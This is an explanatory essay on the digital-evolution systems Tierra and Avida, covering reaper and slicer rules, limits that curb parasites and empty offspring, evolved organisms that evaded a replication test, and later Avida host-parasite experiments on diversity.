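The reaper chooses its victims by means of a queue:

1. A newborn organism enters at the bottom.
2. When the system needs memory, the reaper kills the organism at the top.
3. An organism whose instruction fails moves up one place, unless the one ahead of it has made more errors.
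4. An organism that succeeds at either of two difficult instructions moves down one place, unless it has made more errors than the one below it.

In the Tierra manual, Ray and colleagues identify the difficult instructions as MAL, which requests memory, and DIVIDE. A successful reproduction therefore moves an organism down two places in the reaper queue. This makes little difference in a full soup of about 375 organisms, because each death moves every organism below it up a place, and roughly 375 organisms die in each generation. The manual's record of the ancestor shows no errors in its first two reproductions, so healthy organisms die more or less in order of age. Ray found that when the soup had just filled up, most organisms reproduced only once before they died.

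The reaper does most of its killing when an organism requests memory with the MAL instruction and no free block is large enough. It then frees memory until the request fits, but it never kills the organism that made the request.

### Parasites without a host in range

A parasite with no host in range moves up the reaper queue because its calls fail, and in 0045aaa this can happen quickly. When its call finds no copy procedure, its instruction pointer skips the template and reaches DIVIDE, which also fails because the parasite has copied nothing into its daughter cell. The pointer then jumps back to MAL, which fails because the parasite already holds a block of exactly the size it requests. The next instruction is the call again.

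Under the manual's rules, three of every four instructions that a stranded parasite executes are errors. At that rate, it could move past 375 error-free organisms in the reaper queue in about 500 instructions, fewer than a host needs to copy itself once.

More parasites are stranded when hosts are rarer. If a search covers five neighbours, and hosts and parasites lie in random order, the chance that none of the five is a host is about 3 percent when half the population are hosts and 59 percent when only a tenth are. These rough estimates suggest that the penalty matters little until hosts are quite rare.

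In the manual's version of Tierra, the search distance is five times the average length of an adult organism. The distance therefore shrinks as short parasites take over, so a parasite's search still covers about five neighbours. A fixed distance would have covered more.

The reaper has no specific rule for parasites. A parasite with a host in range need not make errors, and it moves down two places each time it reproduces, just as its host does. The queue therefore limits parasites when they outnumber their hosts, but does not stop them from spreading when hosts are plentiful.

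Errors also have no immediate effect on survival before the soup fills up, because the reaper is not yet killing. The manual's sample settings start a run with one parasite, 0045aaa, between two ancestors, with 10,000 empty instructions on either side of it. That gap is far greater than the parasite's search distance, so it cannot reproduce until the hosts' descendants come within range. Its errors in the meantime still move it up the reaper's queue, which puts it closer to being killed once the reaper starts.

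### Killing partly at random

In Ray's 1991 paper, the reaper always kills the organism at the top of the queue. An early draft of Ray (1992) describes the same rule. The file dates from April 1992, but its cover note lists talks in September 1991 as upcoming, so Ray probably wrote the text before then.

The manual also describes a setting, ReapRndProp, that makes death partly random. It sets how much of the queue, counting from the top, the reaper picks from at random. The sample value of 0.3 means the top 30 percent. At 0, the reaper still kills the organism at the top, and at 1 it picks from the whole queue. Ray and colleagues do not say when or why they introduced the setting, but it appears in a parameter file from 17 May 1995.

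With 375 organisms, the top 30 percent is about 112. Each organism in that group has about a 1 in 112 chance of being the next to die, wherever it ranks within the group. A stranded parasite still climbs quickly into the group, but further errors then don't raise its chance of dying. On average it survives about 112 more deaths, or nearly a third of a generation, during which a new host may be born nearby. Parasites should therefore survive somewhat better under random killing than under the original rule.

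At a setting of 1, neither errors nor age would affect an organism's chance of dying. Running the same community at 0 and at 1 would show how much the reaper's penalty for errors holds parasites back. Parasites would probably still decline when hosts became scarce, since a parasite without a host cannot reproduce, but they should die off more slowly.

Another change to the reaper fixed a problem the designers had caused. From version 4.0, users could have offspring placed near their mothers. The reaper, which ignored location when it followed the queue, might then kill many organisms elsewhere before it freed any space near the mother. Populations had difficulty growing, so Ray and colleagues added an option that restricts the killing to that area. The manual's page on the assembler for version 4.0 dates from September 1992, which suggests that the option is no older than about that time.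 No organism had exploited this problem, so the option was not a patch in the sense used here.

### Equal turns favour short programs

The slicer keeps the organisms in a circular queue and gives each in turn a slice, or number of instructions to execute. A newborn joins just ahead of its mother, so every other organism gets a turn before it does.

The slicer can give an organism of *n* instructions a slice of *n<sup>p</sup>*, where *p* is what Ray called the slicer power. Slices are equal when *p* is 0. A power below 1 favours short organisms, and a power above 1 favours long ones.

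In the ancestor's code, the copying loop executes ten instructions for each one it copies. *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life* (Thearling and Ray, 1994) gives the same figure. The rest of a reproduction adds nine, so a program *n* instructions long executes about 10*n* + 9 instructions for each copy after the first. For the ancestor, this is 809, which matches the manual and is slightly lower than the 813 in Ray's 1991 paper. The parasite 0045aaa uses the same copying loop, so it should need about 459.

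The following estimates assume that the parasite always has a host in range. For equal slices, they use the manual's sample value of 25 instructions.

| Slice | Turns per copy, host of 80 | Turns per copy, parasite of 45 | Parasite's copying time relative to host's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, 25 instructions | 32.4 | 18.4 | 57% |
| *n*<sup>0.5</sup> | 90.5 | 68.4 | 76% |
| *n* | 10.1 | 10.2 | 101% |
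| *n*<sup>1.5</sup> | 1.1 | 1.5 | 134% |

When every program gets an equal slice of processor time, the parasite makes about seven copies in the time the host takes to make four. If slices are proportional to program length, the parasite can still use the host's code, but it no longer copies itself faster than the host. It still risks having no host code within reach, so it would probably decline slowly relative to hosts, which can always reproduce.

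The sample settings give each program a random slice of processor time between 0 and 50, so slices are equal on average whatever the program's length. Someone who ran Tierra with these settings would therefore have given short programs, including parasites, the full advantage of being short.

### What happened under different slicer settings

By 1991, Ray had studied in detail the ecology of only those communities that evolved under selection for small size, and they generally contained many parasites. He also did much longer runs, of up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, in which each organism's slice of processor time was proportional to its length. In those runs, organisms 80 to 90 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another one or two million, organisms about 400 to 800 instructions long replaced them.

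Ray mentions no parasites in his account of these long runs. This fits the estimate, but it is weak evidence that proportional slices suppressed parasites, because he was describing changes in length and may not have looked for them. He had also raised the search distance to 10,000 instructions. At that distance a parasite would almost always find a copy procedure, so this change should have helped parasites while the slicer setting hurt them. Varying the slicer power while keeping the search distance the same would separate the two effects.

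When Ray set the slicer to favour large organisms, their length usually rose steadily and levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions. In one run it kept rising past 23,000.

However, two of the long-running communities died out soon after their dominant organisms grew from about 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate as the organisms grew. At his usual rate, an organism of 1,000 instructions would have had an average of 0.4 to 1 errors in every copy, and he suspected that mutations had "melted" the genomes. The manual's later settings define the mutation rate per generation instead, so about one organism in eight has a copying error, whatever its length.

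Tierra offers another way of sharing processor time, which Ray and colleagues describe as photons falling on the soup. A photon strikes a random address, and the organism there gets a slice of processor time. The length of the slice depends on how well the code around that address matches a chosen pattern, by default the misspelled word "chlorophill" read as a series of instructions. Organisms are hit in proportion to their length, so a short parasite has no advantage. But an organism could gain processor time by filling spare space with the pattern, whether or not those instructions did anything useful.

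### Getting more processor time with more processors

From version 4.1, a Tierran organism can create extra processors by executing an instruction called SPLIT. The slicer gives each processor a full slice, so the organism can get more processor time in a way that does not depend on its length or its neighbours.

Thearling and Ray wrote an ancestor of 82 instructions that used two processors to copy itself, one for each half of its code. Compared with an ancestor with one processor, it needed about five cycles per instruction copied instead of ten, and could leave nearly twice as many offspring. They left any increase beyond two processors to evolution, up to a limit of 16 per organism, which they called arbitrary.

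In one run of Tierra, parasites were successful until about 150 million cycles, when most organisms became resistant. At about 215 million cycles, organisms with four processors appeared. They reproduced 30 percent faster and took over, even though they had 52 instructions and the previously dominant organisms had 44. Fifteen of the 52 did nothing except make the length a multiple of four, so the four processors could divide the copying evenly.

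The longer program won because the slicer allocated time by processor, not by organism. Limiting each organism's share of processor time would therefore have required regulating the number of processors as well as the length of a slice. Here the designers wanted organisms to use more processors and had added instructions to make this easier. With an earlier, less suitable set of instructions, no organism in a typical run had evolved to use more than its ancestor's two processors.

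### Preventing mass killings and swarms of tiny offspring

Tierra applies several of its limits when an organism requests memory or tries to divide. In the manual, Ray and colleagues explain three of these limits by describing what mutants would do without them.

The MaxMalMult setting limits a memory request to three times the organism's own size, so an ancestor can request at most 240 instructions. Without this limit, a mutant could request the whole soup and make the reaper kill nearly everything in it. The mutant would survive, since the reaper does not kill the organism that made the request. But it might not gain anything, because with a size far too large in its registers, it would spend an extremely long time copying mostly other organisms' remains into its daughter cell.

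The limit still allows larger organisms to evolve, because offspring can be up to three times as long as their parents. A lineage that starts at 80 instructions could exceed 23,000 in as few as six births.

MAL also fails if the organism already holds a second block of exactly the requested size. The manual gives no reason for this rule, but without it a program could have prolonged its life by requesting the same block again and again, because each successful MAL moves an organism down the reaper queue. As the manual states the rule, a program could get round it by alternating between two sizes, though Ray and colleagues do not report any that did.

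MinCellSize sets the minimum size of offspring. Without it, a mutant that measured itself as three instructions long would need to execute only about 39 instructions per birth, and could produce about 20 offspring in the time a normal host takes to produce one. These offspring could not copy themselves with their own code, but if every organism got equal slices of processor time, each would get as much as a full-sized organism.

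The manual's sample settings give the minimum as 12 instructions, but its explanation of the settings gives 8. The sample file dates from May 1995, while the explanation begins with a heading from December 1993, so Ray and colleagues may have raised the minimum in between. Both values are well below the 27 instructions of the shortest parasite or cheater that Ray studied. They are also below the 22 instructions of the shortest evolved organism known to copy itself unaided. The rule therefore excluded debris without affecting any known form of exploitation.

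### Requiring a mother to copy enough

The setting MovPropThrDiv makes a division fail if the mother has copied too few instructions into the daughter cell. At the sample value of 0.7, a mother of 80 instructions making a daughter of the same length has to copy at least 56. According to Ray and colleagues, mutants would otherwise "spew out large numbers of empty cells".

For example, when a stranded parasite's call fails, its instruction pointer goes straight to DIVIDE, although the parasite has copied nothing. Without the rule, the parasite would release an empty offspring of 45 instructions on every pass through its loop. A mutant host with a damaged call to its copy procedure would do the same.

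Such a cell can contain old code, because the reaper leaves the code of dead organisms in place. If a dead host happened to fill exactly the same block, the new organism would be a copy of that host, even though its mother had copied none of the code. It would start to run the host's code and might be able to reproduce.

The rule counts how many instructions the mother copies, regardless of where it puts them. Ray and colleagues acknowledge in the manual that all 56 could go to the same spot. The offspring would then pass the check with one copied instruction and 79 that were already there. They do not report that any organism evolved to do this, and there is little reason why one should have, since an offspring that passes the check must still be able to reproduce to leave descendants.

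The manual is inconsistent about how many instructions a mother must copy before giving birth. In one place the minimum is 70 percent of the mother's size, and in another it is 70 percent of the daughter's. This affects whether the parasite 0045aaa can be born, because the mutant that produces it has 80 instructions but copies only 45. If the rule used the mother's size, the mutant would have to copy 56, and the birth would fail. If it used the daughter's size, the mutant would have to copy only 32, and the birth would succeed.

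The parasite appeared in the manual's logged run that began with a single ancestor. If that run used the value of 0.7 from the sample settings, which have the same date, the program probably compared the number of copies with the daughter's size. The other version would have accidentally blocked the usual origin of this parasite, although hosts of 80 instructions could still have produced parasites of 56 or more.

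Tierra also has stricter checks, which experimenters can use to restrict or stop evolution. One requires offspring to have the same length as their parents, and another requires exactly the same code. The first would prevent an 80-instruction host from producing a 45-instruction parasite. An 80-instruction mutant with a broken copy procedure could still live as a parasite, but it would not have the advantage of being shorter than its host. The second would reject empty cells and every other faulty copy, but it would also stop evolution by rejecting all variation. A check on births in an evolving population therefore has to allow some imperfect offspring, and Avida's designers used similar partial checks.

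### When the limits on births appeared

Ray and colleagues give no dates for these three limits, and neither Ray's 1991 paper nor the early draft mentions them. The limits may already have existed, since both papers describe the system in general terms and could have left out minor settings. By 1991 Tierra recorded how many instructions an organism had copied into each of its first two offspring. MovPropThrDiv uses this count, but Ray presented it only as information to save with each genome.

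Like the minimum size, the rule against empty cells was probably added to fix a problem the designers had seen, since the manual describes what mutants will do without it. The explanation of MaxMalMult covers only what the limit prevents. Someone who understood the reaper could have foreseen that danger, so this limit may have been a precaution.

There is no sign that these limits led to other abuses in place of the ones they prevented, but the manual does not record what the same kinds of mutants did after each rule was introduced. The limits did not affect ordinary parasites, which request a block of memory of reasonable size, fill it completely and produce offspring well above the minimum length.

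### Why execute protection was left out

The most direct way to stop parasites in Tierra was to forbid organisms from running each other's code, by raising the permission code for other organisms' memory from 2, the default, to 3.

The table shows how some of these codes should affect the parasite 0045aaa and the hyper-parasite 0080gai. These are predictions based on how the two organisms work, not results from reported runs.

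| Code for others' memory | Forbidden | Parasite 0045aaa | Hyper-parasite 0080gai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Can use a host's copy procedure | Can make a parasite copy it |
| 2 | Writing | Can use a host's copy procedure | Can make a parasite copy it |
| 3 | Writing and executing | Cannot use a living host's code | Cannot capture a parasite |
| 6 | Writing and reading | Can use a host's copy procedure | Can capture a parasite, but gains no copies |
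| 7 | All three | Cannot use a living host's code | Cannot capture a parasite |

Under Code 3, parasites could still have run the instructions that dead hosts leave in free memory, which has a separate code. About a fifth of a full soup is free, so parasites might have survived this way in small numbers unless the designer had also forbidden execution in free memory.

Changing the code from 2 to 3 had no effect in the version of Tierra that Ray and colleagues distributed on disk, because it enforced only write protection unless users recompiled it. They left out read and execute protection because these would slow the system down. Execute protection would probably slow it the most. Tierra has to check read and write permissions only when an organism copies an instruction, and copying accounts for about one in ten of the instructions the ancestor executes. To enforce execute protection, it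 would have to check every instruction.

Ray's 1991 paper describes only write protection, and Ray and colleagues do not say when they added the options for read and execute protection. By the time users could turn on execute protection, parasites were probably one of the things they most wanted to see in Tierra.

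## Avida gives each organism its own memory

Each organism in Avida has its own processor with its own memory, and the processor normally cannot reach another organism's memory. Parasites of Ray's kind therefore cannot work in Avida, and the system does not have to check every instruction before an organism runs it, as Tierra would have had to do to keep parasites out. Avida's designers seem to have had other reasons for separating the memories.

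### Adami's difficulties with Tierra

Chris Adami began experimenting with Tierra in 1992. According to Ofria and Wilke, he wanted organisms to evolve solutions to mathematical problems he chose, without specifying the method. He planned to monitor the numbers that each organism read and wrote. If an organism wrote the sum of two numbers it had read, it would receive extra processor time. If this bonus exceeded the time the addition took, the organism could spend the difference on copying itself.

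Adami got some simple tasks to evolve in Tierra but ran into many limitations. In the summer of 1993, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined him to write a new system with more detailed settings and more precise measurements.

Adami and Brown (1994), in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, traced two of Tierra's limitations to its rule that any organism could affect any other. This made it impractical to divide a large population among several computers. It also tended to make the population uniform, because the descendants of an improved organism could replace organisms anywhere in the soup, even if that organism was an evolutionary dead end.

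### A grid of small computers

Avida places its organisms on a rectangular grid whose opposite edges join, so no organism lives at a border. Each occupied square has a simulated processor and a memory, which at birth holds only the organism's own program. The memory is circular, so an instruction pointer that passes the last instruction returns to the first instead of running into a neighbour's code.

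An Avida organism copies itself in much the same steps as Tierra's ancestor. When the organism requests memory for the copy, however, Avida adds it to the end of the organism's own program, and the divide instruction later cuts the extended program in two. Avida then gives the new program a processor on a nearby square and removes any organism already there.

In the 1994 version, the offspring replaced the oldest organism in the immediate neighbourhood. Avida has no queue like the reaper's, so a birth affects only the squares around the parent, and an improved program has to spread across the grid step by step.

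To see whether this preserved diversity, Adami and Brown recorded how long each genotype, or exact sequence of instructions, survived. In both systems, the number of genotypes of age *τ* fell roughly as *τ<sup>−D</sup>* up to a cut-off. *D* was at least 1.6 in Tierra and about 1.14 in Avida. At those values, genotypes ten times as old are about 40 times rarer in Tierra and about 14 times rarer in Avida.

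Adami and Brown attributed the longer lives of Avida's genotypes to local interaction. Their samples were large, with 184,767 genotypes from Tierra and 121,703 from Avida, but the systems differed in more than the grid. The mutation rate was about three times higher in the Avida runs, and Tierra's organisms could use each other's code. Running Tierra with execute protection would have shown whether parasites contributed to the shorter lives of its genotypes.

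The grid did not maintain diversity indefinitely. The science writer Carl Zimmer reported in Discover (2005) that until recently a typical Avida experiment had ended with a single dominant organism.

### What would happen to 0045aaa

Tierra and Avida use different languages, so an experimenter would have to translate the parasite 0045aaa before putting it into Avida. Suppose someone translated it without changing its logic and placed it next to a complete host.

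The parasite would begin normally. It would find the templates that mark its beginning and end, since both are in its own code, and calculate its size as 45. Avida would grant its request for memory by adding 45 empty places to the end of its program.

0045aaa would fail when it called the copy procedure. It has no copy procedure of its own, and the search would cover only its own memory, so it could not reach the one on the next square. Like a stranded parasite in Tierra, it would keep trying and failing to divide, and the host would lose only the use of one square until a neighbour's offspring replaced 0045aaa.

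This parasite, 0045aaa, would not arise in Avida by its usual route. The mutant that produces it in Tierra also has to borrow a neighbour's copy procedure, so in Avida that mutant would be sterile.

The hyper-parasite's defence would take time and bring no benefit, since no other organism's pointer could enter its code. Natural selection would therefore favour organisms without the defence. Social organisms and their cheaters would fail because they need pointers to pass from one organism to another.

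### No sign that parasites were the reason

Adami and Brown do not mention parasites in the 1994 paper. They wanted local interaction, greater diversity, a system that could run on many processors, and organisms that could learn set tasks. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Evolution of genetic codes* (1999), Ofria describes Avida as a way to collect strong statistics over more generations than biologists can observe. He does not mention parasites there either. Adami later wrote that the design had emphasised "simplicity and accountability" from the beginning.

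Ofria and Wilke give five scientific reasons for using a system like Avida:

- It offers a second example of evolution to compare with life on Earth.
- It allows experiments that are impossible with living things, such as reversing every neutral mutation.
- It can run much larger and faster experiments. A population of 10,000 can go through 20,000 generations in a day.
- Its organisms really evolve, so the results are not built in.
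- It may produce programs that people would find hard to write.

Avida has no parasites because each organism has private memory, but suppressing parasites is not a documented aim of that design. Ofria and Wilke even count the arms races between hosts and parasites among the things that made Tierra look like a good choice for experiments.

Private memory made organisms much easier to measure. In *Evolution of Genetic Organization in Digital Organisms* (1999), Ofria and Adami measured the fraction of mutations that leave an organism's fitness unchanged. They made every possible single-instruction change to a program and ran each mutant in isolation. With 28 kinds of instruction, a program of 80 instructions has 80 × 27, or 2,160, such mutants. An isolated test would have been misleading in Tierra, where a parasite that flourishes among hosts cannot reproduce alone. Avida's designers may have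 had this advantage in mind, but they do not give it as the reason for private memory.

It is less certain how completely the earliest version separated its organisms. Adami and Brown write that the programs lie in a pool of genetic material, which they compare to Tierra's soup, and that mutations hit the whole pool, including unused parts. But they describe no way for a pointer to move from one program to another. They also write that when several computers share a population, only placing offspring and dividing processor time require communication. If organisms could have run their neighbours' code, pointers would sometimes have had to cross between computers as well.

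Adami and Brown mention no setting that allowed this, and neither do Ofria and Wilke in their history of the system. The 28 standard instructions that Ofria and Adami list in 1999 include jumps, calls and searches, but no instruction for reaching another organism. An early version could still have had an undocumented option. Avida's designers wrote many more instructions than any one experiment uses, and experimenters choose which to include.

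### Rewards for set tasks

With parasites gone, organisms could still compete for processor time, and they could now earn more of it by performing tasks. In the 1994 experiments, the average organism executed 30 instructions per turn. Adami and Brown awarded 7 units for each number an organism read or wrote, 30 for writing back the last number it had read, and 100 for writing the sum of two numbers it had read. An organism could collect each reward up to three times.

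Avida's designers kept the average turn at 30 instructions and divided the time according to each organism's bonus relative to the others. An organism that could add therefore received a much longer turn than average while the skill was rare. Once nearly all organisms could add, an adder received only an average turn, and a newborn that had lost the ability received a much shorter one.

An organism could earn up to 132 units by reading three numbers and writing each one back unchanged. Adami and Brown deliberately rewarded this as a step toward addition. They do not explain the limit of three, but without it organisms might have repeated this easy task many times and faced weaker selection for addition.

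A later experiment that Zimmer describes shows why the smaller rewards mattered. The Avida team wanted organisms to compare two binary numbers digit by digit, which takes at least 19 instructions. They also rewarded simpler operations, and the ability evolved in 23 of 50 trials. When they removed the rewards for simpler operations, it never evolved.

Avida rewards an organism based on the numbers it reads and writes, regardless of the method it uses. The methods that evolved sometimes baffled Adami, but he had wanted organisms to find their own. One way to earn the reward without doing the computation would be to store answers, but Ofria and Adami used random numbers as inputs, so a stored answer would rarely have been right.

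### Checks on births

Avida also checks each birth. According to Ofria and Wilke, division fails if the parent has executed less than half of its own code, has copied instructions into less than half of the offspring's memory, or has produced an offspring outside the experimenter's size limits.

The rule about executed code stops an organism from jumping straight to the divide instruction and from carrying a large amount of code that it never runs. The copying rule prevents empty offspring, much as Tierra's did, and would stop the translated 0045aaa even if its pointer reached the divide instruction thousands of times. Neither rule guarantees that the offspring works. An 80-instruction parent could pass after filling only 40 places, but the offspring would probably be sterile.

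Organisms can also produce altered offspring because their own code copies badly. Adami and Brown found that this caused insertions, deletions and doublings of the whole program, although the system itself changed only single instructions. In Tierra, parasites' faulty copying moved pieces of code between organisms. An Avida organism can copy only from its own memory, so it can lose or repeat its own code but cannot pick up a neighbour's.

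Experimenters who want to control all the variation themselves can discard offspring changed by faulty copying. *Divide settings*, a page of documentation for later versions of Avida, describes two options:

- REQUIRE_EXACT_COPY rejects an offspring that differs from its parent before Avida applies the mutations that it makes at division.
- STERILIZE_UNSTABLE accepts any mutation, provided that the resulting organism would copy itself perfectly if no further mutations occurred.

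Unlike Tierra's test for exact copies, REQUIRE_EXACT_COPY does not stop evolution, because Avida adds mutations after the offspring has passed the check, which removes only changes that happen during copying.

None of these checks removes a sterile organism that is already on the grid. If organisms die only when an offspring replaces them, a population that has stopped reproducing stays there indefinitely. This can happen at very high mutation rates. Adami and Brown note that self-replication stops when mutations hit an organism faster than it can reproduce. Unless the experimenter had set a maximum age, the grid would then stay full of programs that run but never reproduce. These programs do not exploit other organisms.

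### The organisms that stopped replicating in a test

In the best-known case of Avida organisms getting around a rule, Ofria had added the rule for one experiment. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes the story.

Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. An organism can do better in such conditions by performing tasks, which gives it more processor time, or by becoming robust, so that fewer mutations harm it. He wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to keep the organisms from evolving to replicate any faster.

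Every time a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system eliminated it; otherwise, it stayed in the population. Slower mutants had to stay because Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations.

Replication rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, but then began to rise. He found that the test environment always gave organisms the same input numbers, while the inputs in the normal environment varied. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop replicating when they received them. A mutant that did not replicate in the test was no faster than its parent, so it passed. Back in the population, it received other numbers and replicated faster than before.

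The rule may even have protected this behaviour once it had evolved. If the system also measured the parent in the test environment, the parent's rate there would have been zero. The system would then have classed a mutant that could no longer recognise the test as an improvement and eliminated it.

Ofria changed the test so that its inputs came from the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that does a task half the time. It has a 50 percent chance of not doing it during the test, and if it passes, it can still benefit from the task in the population.

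Avida organisms can behave randomly without a random number generator, because their inputs are random. The standard language includes an instruction that compares two numbers and makes the next step depend on the result. An organism that performs its task only when the first input is larger than the second will perform it about half the time.

A test that misses half of these mutants is a weak barrier, because the same kind of mutation can occur repeatedly. If ten mutants each have an even chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is over 99.9 percent. The offspring of a mutant that passes inherit its mutation, and the system tests them only if they mutate again.

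Ofria finally stopped relying on the separate test. As the experiment ran, he tracked replication rates along each line of descent and eliminated any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Lehman and colleagues call this fix successful. Organisms could no longer pass by replicating slowly in the test and then benefit from replicating faster in the world.

### Two accounts of the same episode

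This account is a recollection without published data. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose the most striking ones. Contributors, including Ofria, became co-authors. The account omits how many runs Ofria did, how long each stage lasted and what the evolved code looked like.

Zimmer's article shows that Ofria was telling the story 13 years earlier, but some details differ. In Zimmer's version, Ofria simply wanted to see what would happen if he stopped organisms from adapting. When they detected the test, they stopped processing numbers, whereas in the later account they stopped replicating. Either behaviour would have passed the test, since an organism that performed no tasks would have lost its bonus and replicated more slowly. Zimmer does not mention random inputs or the final fix, and quotes Ofria as saying, "I can't get them to stop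 adapting." Ofria may not have found the solution yet, or Zimmer may have left it out.

The difference bears on whether the random inputs displaced the exploit. If the organisms stopped replicating altogether, they would have needed to recognise the test inputs quite precisely, because they would have lost offspring whenever they mistook the normal environment for the test. Performing tasks at random would then have been a new method, which became useful when Ofria blocked the old one.

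But if the organisms only stopped performing tasks, a crude comparison of two inputs could have been enough to hide a task. With fixed inputs, the comparison could have given the same result in every test and hidden the task completely. With random inputs, the same code would have hidden it about half the time. Ofria's change would then have made an existing exploit less reliable, and the organisms may not have needed a new one.

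Lehman and colleagues' version is more detailed and supports displacement. It includes an exploit, a patch that closed it and a later exploit that worked differently. The causal link is also plausible, since performing a task at random helps an organism pass only if its behaviour in the test can vary. But the account lacks a comparison. Ofria could have continued several copies of the same population, some with fixed test inputs and some with random ones, and measured how often organisms in each group began to perform tasks at random.

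Randomising the inputs worked better in another experiment in the collection. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learned which objects were safe to eat. They presented food and poison alternately, and networks evolved that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. Randomising the order solved the problem. Guessing was a poor strategy for these networks because they had to choose correctly again and again, whereas one of Ofria's mutants needed to get past the test only once.

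## Avida's later settings that admit parasites

Avida gives each organism its own memory, which keeps out the kind of parasites found in Ray's Tierra. When Avida's developers later wanted to study parasites, they had to build a way for one organism to get inside another.

In the version of Avida that Ofria and Wilke described in 2004, organisms affected one another by overwriting neighbours with their offspring and by competing for processor time. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), a paper about a newer artificial world, describes parasitism in that version as often a matter of competing for processor time. This is a very broad use of the word, because an organism that earns a larger share by adding two numbers can still reproduce without its neighbours.

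Zaman, Devangam and Ofria (2011), in *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity*, introduced parasites that live inside a host and run on its processor time. They compared these parasites to lambda phage, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus has to attach to receptors on the bacterium's surface, which the bacterium needs to take in food. The bacterium can become resistant by changing its receptors, but the virus can then evolve to attach to the new ones.

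In Avida, logic functions act as the receptors. A logic function turns one or two binary numbers into another. NOT reverses every digit, for example, and EQU gives a 1 wherever two numbers have the same digit. A host must perform at least one of nine such functions to obtain the resource it needs to divide. Performing a function also exposes the host to any parasite that performs the same one.

### How a parasite infects a host

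1. A parasite inside a host copies its own code, one instruction at a time.
2. It then executes an instruction called inject, where a free-living organism would execute the divide instruction.
3. Avida picks a location in the world at random. The infection fails if the location is empty or if the organism there already has a parasite.
4. Avida compares the functions that the parasite and the potential host perform. The infection fails if they have none in common.
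5. Otherwise, the new parasite becomes a thread in the host. A thread is a separate sequence of execution, so the parasite's program runs alongside the host's and uses some of its processor time.

Under Avida's later settings, a parasite can infect a host if both programs compute at least one of the same functions, even if they do so with completely different code. In Tierra, a parasite instead finds its host through a matching pattern in the code itself.

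Many injections fail. The world in the 2011 experiments had 14,400 locations, and without parasites, hosts filled about 10,000 of them. At that density, 31 percent of injections would land on an empty location and fail, even if every host were susceptible. If half of the hosts already had parasites, about 65 percent would fail. Parasites therefore spread more slowly as they become common, much as Tierra's parasites do when they run short of hosts.

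Unlike Tierra's 0045aaa, an Avida parasite has all the code it needs to copy itself but no processor time of its own. A ban on running other organisms' code would therefore not affect it. Private memory would block it, but Avida's designers deliberately made an exception for the inject instruction.

### Settings for parasites

Experimenters can set a parasite's virulence, which is the probability that it takes any given processor cycle from its host. At a virulence of 0.5, host and parasite share the cycles equally, so the host takes about twice as long as usual to reproduce. At 0.8 the host takes about five times as long, and at 1 it stops running.

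Zaman and colleagues found that host and parasite numbers stabilized at a virulence of 0.5. At a virulence of 1, the numbers rose and fell in Lotka–Volterra cycles. Parasites at this setting killed their hosts and used them for energy, so they resembled predators more than Tierra's parasites did.

The group chose a virulence of 0.8 for their main experiments. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues kept that value and most of the other settings in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014). Avida measures time in updates, and the average organism executes 30 instructions in each update.

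| Setting | 2011 experiments | 2014 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Virulence | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Parasites per host | At most one | At most one |
| First parasites | In 400 locations, after 3,000 updates | 400 parasites, after 2,000 updates |
| Mutations per host offspring, on average | 0.25 | 0.25 at the start |
| Mutations per parasite offspring, on average | 0.5 | 0.5 at the start |
| Length of run | 200,000 updates | 500,000 updates |

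Experimenters can also change the rule for matching parasites with hosts. Fortuna and colleagues mention two alternatives from biology, the gene-for-gene and matching-allele models. In the usual matching-allele model, a parasite has to match its host exactly, so sharing one of several functions would not be enough.

Two of the 2011 rules limited how hosts could respond to infection. The group capped each organism at two threads, one for the host and one for a parasite, and left out the instructions for creating or controlling threads. They explain that a host could otherwise have become resistant just by creating more threads. They do not say whether they had seen hosts do this, so they may have added the rule either to fix a problem or to prevent one.

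Another rule removed the parasite whenever its host divided, leaving both parent and offspring uninfected. Parasites could spread only by injection, so they gained nothing directly from their host's reproduction. If hosts had passed parasites on to their offspring, natural selection might have favoured milder parasites. Fortuna and colleagues write that, under the right conditions, parasites in Avida may even evolve to benefit their hosts.

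Under this rule, an infected host can clear its infection by reproducing, but the parasite has plenty of time to spread first. The first hosts in the 2014 experiments took 63 updates to reproduce, and the first parasites took 23. A host left with a fifth of its processor time would need about 315 updates to reproduce, long enough for 13 generations of parasites.

### The effect of parasites on diversity

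Ray had compared one Tierra run with a parasite and one without. The 2011 Avida experiments compared 50 populations with parasites and 50 without. Every run began with a 320-instruction host that could perform only NOT. The 80-instruction parasites could also perform only NOT, so a host had to lose NOT and gain another function to escape them.

Zaman and colleagues counted each combination of the nine functions as one type of host, which allows 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, types. They measured diversity with the Shannon index,

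*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*,

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the fraction of hosts that belong to type *i*. The index is higher when there are more types and when their numbers are more even. A population of *N* equally common types has an index of ln *N*.

Parasites raised the index by 1.784, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.506 to 2.063. This increase is equivalent to about six times as many equally common types.

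The group then repeated the runs but switched off mutation halfway through, after 100,000 updates. No new types could appear after that, but parasites still raised the index by 1.15, equivalent to about three times as many types. Parasites therefore helped to preserve existing diversity as well as to produce more. They may do this by infecting the most common type of host most often, which gives rare types an advantage. The group also suggested that resistant hosts may compete less well when parasites are scarce, but had not yet distinguished between the two explanations.

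The comparison left out nine of the 50 communities with parasites, because the parasites had died out either with or without continued mutation. Excluding them probably makes the effect look somewhat larger than it would if every introduction of parasites counted. The measure of diversity also favours a large effect, since it counts the functions that determine which hosts the parasites can infect.

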